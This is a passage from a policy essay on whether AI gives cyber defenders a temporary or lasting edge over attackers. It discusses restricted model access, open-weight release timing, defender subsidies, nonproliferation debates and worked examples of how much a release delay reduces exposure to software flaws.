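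An expiry date on exclusive access would limit how long a privileged group could keep a capability to itself. If defenders had exclusive use of a model for six months and comparable open-weight models arrived around the end of that period, ending the exclusivity would give attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. OpenAI already relaxes some limits as models age. Daybreak Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, while only Daybreak Red users get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI decides when to make these changes rather than following a fixed timetable.

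A fixed expiry date could also force the company to release an unusually strong model, as Mythos Preview was in the spring, before open-weight models had caught up. The company could instead end the exclusivity when independent testers found that an open-weight model could do the same work. Even then, the privileged group would probably already have the next model, so expiry would limit its advantage without ending it.

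Small defenders also need money and help. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. OpenAI says it is working to help organizations with limited resources, including local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. But a company can change its terms, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying does not guarantee money or access to a model. The credits may also turn small organizations into long-term customers.

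A public service could buy access from several AI companies, search widely used software for flaws and help small organizations install the fixes. The repairs would remain if the contracts ended, so the public would depend less on any one supplier. But the service would know where many organizations were vulnerable, so it would need a legal duty to report flaws to developers instead of passing them to intelligence agencies.

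Leicht also wants to spread power within and beyond the government. He favors keeping civilian agencies involved, protecting whistleblowers and passing legislation soon, before officials establish stronger controls on their own. He thinks independent testing organizations could make it harder for intelligence agencies to claim that only they have the necessary expertise. He accepts that these measures would reduce the concentration of power but not eliminate it, because he expects governments to respond to real security risks by taking more control.

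Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to reduce the need to choose trusted defenders. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he calls for faster work on technologies that favor defense, especially those that people can use without a central authority. His examples include cleaner air, more secure software and Community Notes, in which social network users add corrections that people with different views find helpful.

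Buterin argues that free and decentralized societies are more likely to last where defense is easy. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade. By the same reasoning, a person with secure software and protection against disease has less need to trade freedom for a government's protection.

He also supports zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing anything else. A researcher might use one to prove that she has a valid security qualification without giving her name. The AI company would then hold less data, but it would find it harder to trace her if she misused the model. The proof also wouldn't show that she had good intentions.

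This approach works best for structural protections that anyone can copy. It is harder to apply to the newest models, which only a few companies can afford to train. It also takes time, and in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin accepts that defensive technology may not arrive soon enough if AI advances very quickly. As a last resort, he suggests giving international bodies a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The chips would need regular approval from those bodies, which could only approve all the chips or none, so that they couldn't favor one country or company.

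### Could wide access bring more surveillance?

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) suggests why spreading dangerous capabilities could lead to more central control. Bostrom asks what would happen if anyone could make a nuclear weapon from simple materials. Most people would never use one, but a few would, and they might be enough to destroy civilization.

Bostrom says the world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition," where governments can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something almost everyone condemns, and countries can't reliably solve their common problems together. People's motives also vary so much that someone would probably use any weapon that became easy to get. If a technology let one small group cause a catastrophe that nobody could defend against, Bostrom argues, the world could protect itself only with much stronger policing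 and global government.

Bostrom's most extreme example is a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI would watch for signs that someone was making a weapon, and officials would check suspicious cases. He presents this as a thought experiment about what people might have to consider if a sufficiently dangerous technology became widely available, and he recognizes that such a system could enable terrible oppression.

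Governments might adopt some of these measures in a panic after an attack, without the safeguards they would have included if they had planned ahead. Leicht gives the example of the Patriot Act, the US surveillance law that Congress passed weeks after September 11, which gave the executive more power. Keeping the most dangerous capabilities restricted for a while could therefore protect freedom as well as safety.

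Bostrom's argument applies only where a small number of attackers could cause a catastrophe and defenders could do little to stop them. Most hacking doesn't meet that condition. Societies have lived with cybercrime for decades without watching everyone all the time, and they can usually recover from a failed or limited attack. An easy way to make a new pandemic would come much closer to meeting the condition.

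If Buterin's preferred defenses, such as cleaner air and good respirators, made outbreaks much easier to control, governments would have less reason to watch everyone who might start one. Until those defenses are widespread, Bostrom's argument gives a strong reason to restrict the most dangerous biological capabilities, but a much weaker reason to let a few companies and governments decide who can use advanced tools to protect their own software.

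## What should laboratories and governments do under each reading?

On either reading, an AI company should restrict a dangerous new model at first and let defenders use it before attackers have anything similar. After that, the advice depends on the reading.

| Decision | If the lag is a one-time window | If the lag is a standing advantage |
|---|---|---|
| How long to restrict a new model | Until protection is in place or attackers have a similar model | Until defenders are using a better one |
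| Whom to give it to first | People who can fix software or equipment that many others use | People who guard important targets, until all those targets are covered |
| When to permit open-weight release | After protection is in place | When defenders' newer models can reliably beat it |
| What to spend money on | Hardening | New models and continuous defense |

### How long to restrict a new model

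In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview private because hackers could exploit it, according to *In the Wake of Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI Has a New Cybersecurity Model*. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that Anthropic had no plans to make the model generally available. The company wanted the members of Project Glasswing to repair important software before similar models spread, a plan that treats the lag as a one-time window.

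On that argument, the restrictions should end once attackers can download an equally strong model. With a six-month lag, Anthropic should lift most of them after about six months, even if defenders haven't finished their repairs.

Anthropic has also restricted Mythos 5.2, a later and better model. That makes sense if the lag is a standing advantage, because defenders should then always have the newest model to themselves. A company can, without contradiction, open each model as attackers catch up and reserve the next one for defenders.

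The advice to end a restriction assumes that society can protect itself, or at least recover from misuse. If a model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus and no defense was ready, its developer would have good reason to withhold that ability permanently. The advice to keep reserving the newest model assumes that newer models beat older ones. If attackers need only a fixed level of skill, each new restriction only gives defenders some time to prepare.

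Experts writing for the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine mostly take the window view. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, they think restricted access may provide time, but long-term security depends more on building resilient systems as AI capabilities spread. They expect AI to favor attackers in the near term and possibly defenders later, so the main task is to shorten the dangerous period.

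### Whom to give it to first

OpenAI's April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), objected to limiting cyber models to "a very small number of approved partners." It argued that attackers won't wait and can already do real harm with weaker models. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) contrasted this plan with Anthropic's tighter control. The two approaches had become more alike by October, when Anthropic opened its own program to applicants.

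OpenAI gave priority to companies whose work could protect thousands or millions of other people, starting with finance. It planned to reach small hospitals, schools and water utilities through intermediaries, such as companies that manage security for many clients. In August, its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that security companies would build OpenAI's models into their own products.

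If the lag is a one-time window, it makes sense to help software makers first, because one fix can protect everyone who uses a program. This assumes that the makers can fix flaws as fast as they find them. If they can't, they need engineers to repair the code before they need another tool for searching it.

A standing advantage requires wider coverage, because attackers can choose the weakest target. Intermediaries provide that coverage quickly, but TechInformed warns that they also take on more of the oversight of how people use the models. An attacker who breaks into one intermediary may reach all its clients.

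Suppose 200 clinics each have a 10% chance of a break-in every year, so attackers break into 20 on average. A security company with a frontier model cuts each clinic's risk to 2%, or four break-ins a year. But each year there is also a 1% chance that someone breaks into the security company and reaches all 200 clinics, which adds two to the average. The average still falls from 20 to about six, but now all the clinics could fail on the same day. If the chance of a break-in at the security company were 8% or more, the clinics would be no better off on average than without it.

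Governments also want early access. Executive Order 14409, which the US president signed on June 2, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with the most cyber-capable models before release (The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*). If a developer postpones its release to allow for this, other defenders could lose a month of a six-month lag, unless they get access at the same time as the government.

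### When to permit open-weight release

The main dispute about open-weight models is whether governments should try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that they should, because such capabilities often favor attackers. It proposes keeping them from terrorists and small hostile states, much as governments restrict the materials for weapons of mass destruction.

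Governments would track advanced chips, for example with features that report a chip's location, and would help protect leading models from theft. AI companies would have incentives to detect and block malicious use.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, prefer to make society more resilient. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

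- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has shown that the harm will occur.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal democratic process, for example through an emergency declaration.

They don't rule out such measures, but they want stronger reasons for them. They point out that enforcing nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although inspectors could track a scarce material. They expect AI controls to leak constantly, which would push governments toward requiring licenses for models, restricting open-weight releases and perhaps limiting where researchers can travel.

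Hendrycks and colleagues think advanced chips are to AI what enriched uranium is to nuclear weapons, while Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no comparable bottleneck. Each side is partly right. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, so chip controls can slow a country or company that wants to build one. Running a published model takes far fewer, and tracking chips doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Nonproliferation is therefore most promising for capabilities that no open-weight developer has yet.

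Nonproliferation aims to stop terrorists from ever getting the capability, so it relies on neither a window nor a standing advantage. But if the controls slow the spread by only a few months, they create a one-time window, and a government that hasn't also invested in hardening will be unprepared when it closes. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat a strategy that relies mainly on nonproliferation.

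Their own position depends only partly on a window. They accept that early testing and restricted access could give defenders useful time, but they also argue that defenders can succeed with the same tools as attackers. Automatic bug-finding tools such as fuzzers have for years searched software far faster than people can, and anyone can download them. These tools became mainly defensive because defenders had better access to their own systems and paid for much of the tools' development.

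That example supports their case for software, but they admit that earlier transitions were painful. In the early years of internet worms, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. They also think the US government is bad at the patient work that resilience requires, such as passing laws, funding repairs and coordinating agencies. If so, their preferred policy could fail even if they are right about nonproliferation.

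Kapoor and Narayanan's position is harder to defend in biology. They recommend better screening of DNA orders, a precaution that burdens suppliers and customers who have done nothing wrong, so by their own criteria it is somewhat extraordinary too. They can still defend it consistently, because the possible harm is severe and screening restricts far less activity than controls on AI models. But the same reasoning could justify delaying the release of an open-weight model that posed a comparable danger if screening wasn't ready.

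### What a six-month delay is worth

Suppose a developer has an open-weight model ready to publish. Defenders have already used an equally strong closed model to find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and they can fix 100 a month. The open-weight model would let attackers find the same flaws.

That rate is realistic for open-source software. Maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month from Glasswing, and Patch the Planet, which OpenAI introduced in June with the security company Trail of Bits, has moved at a similar pace. By October 25, it had 1,995 findings across 68 projects, and maintainers had accepted 466 fixes, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026).

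The table measures exposure in flaw-months. One flaw that attackers can use for one month counts as one flaw-month.

| What happens | Flaws left when attackers get the model | Total exposure (flaw-months) |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, and repairs start now | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Release in six months, and repairs start now | 400 | 800 |
| Release in six months, and repairs start only then | 1,000 | 5,000 |
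| The developer plans to wait six months, but a rival publishes a similar model after two; repairs start now | 800 | 3,200 |

If defenders use the six months for repairs, the delay cuts total exposure by 84%. If they don't, they face the same exposure half a year later, and at a discount rate of 5% a year, postponing the losses reduces their present value by only about 2.4%. If nobody ever fixed the flaws and people used the software for another five years, the delay would cut exposure by a tenth.

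Users also have to install the fixes. If that takes two months, total exposure is 7,000 flaw-months with an immediate release and 1,800 with a well-used delay, so the reduction falls to 74%. Fixes can also break working software. Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 of its own changes that maintainers had accepted and found 21 cases of this, Exame reports. The company's own review found that none of them weakened a security protection.

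A delay disadvantages legitimate users, including defenders who can't get into the early-access programs. An immediate release might help them fix flaws faster, but in this example it would have to speed up repairs more than sixfold, from 100 a month to 625, to reduce exposure as much as the delay does. That seems unlikely where maintainers' capacity limits the pace of repairs. It could happen with software that nobody has searched for flaws because its owners had no access to a good model.

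On the standing advantage reading, the delay can help defenders even if nobody uses it to harden systems. Under the earlier contest formula, an attacker facing a six-month lead has a 26% chance of success in one attempt. If every open-weight developer always waited another six months, the lead would grow to 12 months and the attacker's chance would fall to 11%. Delaying one release gives this benefit only until the next comparable model comes out on time.

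A government can justify delaying a model's publication by six months if defenders have a plan for that time and enough staff to carry it out, and if no other developer is about to publish a similar model. American officials can't ensure the last condition by themselves, because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models.

### Lasting protection or continuing operations

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint from October 2026, describes the present as a "defender's window," in which AI gives defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage." OpenAI says the window will end when advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. In its April plan, the company hoped to turn the temporary lead in AI into a lasting advantage for defense.

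These statements are consistent if the lasting advantage comes from better software. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI is starting to train models specifically to write highly secure code, and that AI could make formal verification practical. Secure code and formal verification would both keep working after attackers had equally good models.

Brockman also reports asking a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and took an hour to fix them, partly by removing an insecure software library. His example suggests that some organizations can usefully harden their systems without a frontier model, though one simple website is a small test and he thinks many of the problems were probably not exploitable on their own.

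OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* also recommends continuous defense and describes a "Defense Factory," an automated operation that keeps finding, checking and fixing flaws. Brockman says AI now does the first review of almost all of OpenAI's security alerts. The work never ends, but not all of it depends on having a lead, because a properly fixed flaw stays fixed.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this advice, because defenders who run such operations may buy its models. Its $1 billion commitment to defenders, announced on September 3, subsidizes access for six months. Continuing that support forever would amount to $2 billion a year, with a present value of about $40 billion at a 5% discount rate. Much of the benefit will outlast the subsidy if hospitals and utilities use the six months to fix old systems, but if they use it mainly to watch for intruders, they will need other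 funding in the spring of 2027.

The open letter that OpenAI organized puts more emphasis on hardening. More than 120 organizations signed it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI rassemble Microsoft, Google et plus de 120 organisations*, and Business Standard's *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different* lists Anthropic among them. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks every organization to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and replace systems that give users too much access. It recommends cheap models for broad searches and frontier models for the hardest problems. For systems that can't be patched without disrupting an essential service, it recommends other controls.

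The letter also proposes that security companies measure success by how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether their fixes work, rather than by how many flaws they find. It treats the worldwide spread of cyber capabilities as likely, and as potentially good because no single company should control the future. It doesn't call for delaying any open-weight model.

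Some advice applies even if defenders have no lead. Homeland Security News Wire's *Spy Agencies Say AI Can Help Combat AI Cyber Risks* tells defenders to assume that attackers already have equally good AI, and to get basic security right before adding AI tools. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, propose a plan based on Estonia's experience since a national-scale cyberattack in 2007. They want governments to choose the services that must not fail, enforce minimum security standards and automate lawful defense. They accept that some attacks will succeed and try to ensure that none is decisive.

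A government could follow most of this advice on either reading, so it mainly has to decide how to divide its budget. It should spend more on hardening if AI makes it much cheaper to rewrite or verify old software. It should spend more on keeping operations running during attacks if important equipment can't be replaced for years, or if most successful attacks rely on stolen passwords and tricked employees instead of software flaws.

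### Slowing the frontier to gain time

OpenAI's October blueprint also calls for "pacing the frontier," which means slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up. In September, after Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for pacing, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said it did not mean stopping. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman thought companies should begin pacing on their own but would need governments for international coordination.

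Both men were mainly concerned with keeping control of AI. Pacing could also help defenders adapt to the misuse of AI, though only for capabilities that don't exist yet. Once a frontier model has a capability, slowing the next model does little to stop others from reproducing it.

In the earlier examples, a new window opens every four months and each adaptation takes twelve, so society is always working on three adaptations at once. If everyone's progress slowed by half, a new window would open every eight months, and society would be working on one or two at a time. A team that could handle two capabilities at once would no longer fall further behind.

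Pacing, however, weakens a standing advantage. If strength doubles every eight months instead of every four, the chance of success for an attacker six months behind rises from 26% to 37%. Defenders who rely on having better models therefore have a reason to oppose pacing, even though those who rely on hardening have a reason to support it.

On November 30, OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should become relative to people. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved.

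A limit on the leaders would act like a performance ceiling. Followers would catch up unless the limit rose, and any that ignored it would overtake the leaders. OpenAI wants the same standards for the whole industry, partly because its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Its proposal is consistent with a one-time window, but a standing advantage would last only if followers had lower limits than the leaders or defenders could use much more computing power.

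President Trump has rejected calls to slow down. He said the United States must keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins," according to Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'*. That is an argument for a standing advantage between countries, and it has little bearing on criminals, who can use an open-weight model from either country.

### What the US government had adopted by December 2026

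Executive Order 14409 combines the two approaches. It creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, which suits a one-time window. It also requests early access to each new model that meets the government's criteria, which could support a standing advantage. The Cipher Brief reports that the order is also meant to get defensive AI to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

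Early access under the order is voluntary, and so is the time that companies give defenders before release. OpenAI has asked for stronger rules. In June, its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a wider plan to make society resilient and a stronger role for CAISI, the government's testing body. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend safeguards, but could not approve or block a release, according to passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

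Under that proposal, companies would still decide how long the window lasted. A mandatory evaluation could show that hospitals or software makers needed more time, but CAISI couldn't make a developer wait. To guarantee that time, a government would need the legal power to delay a release. The power would need clear criteria and an expiry date to prevent unexplained restrictions like the one Anthropic faced in June.

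In its October blueprint, OpenAI asks governments to require organizations to secure the systems they control, whether they develop, host or use AI models. These duties would help under either reading and would still apply if the lag disappeared.

The clearest binding measure is in biology, where the new DNA-screening policy will apply in full to researchers with federal grants from October 2027.
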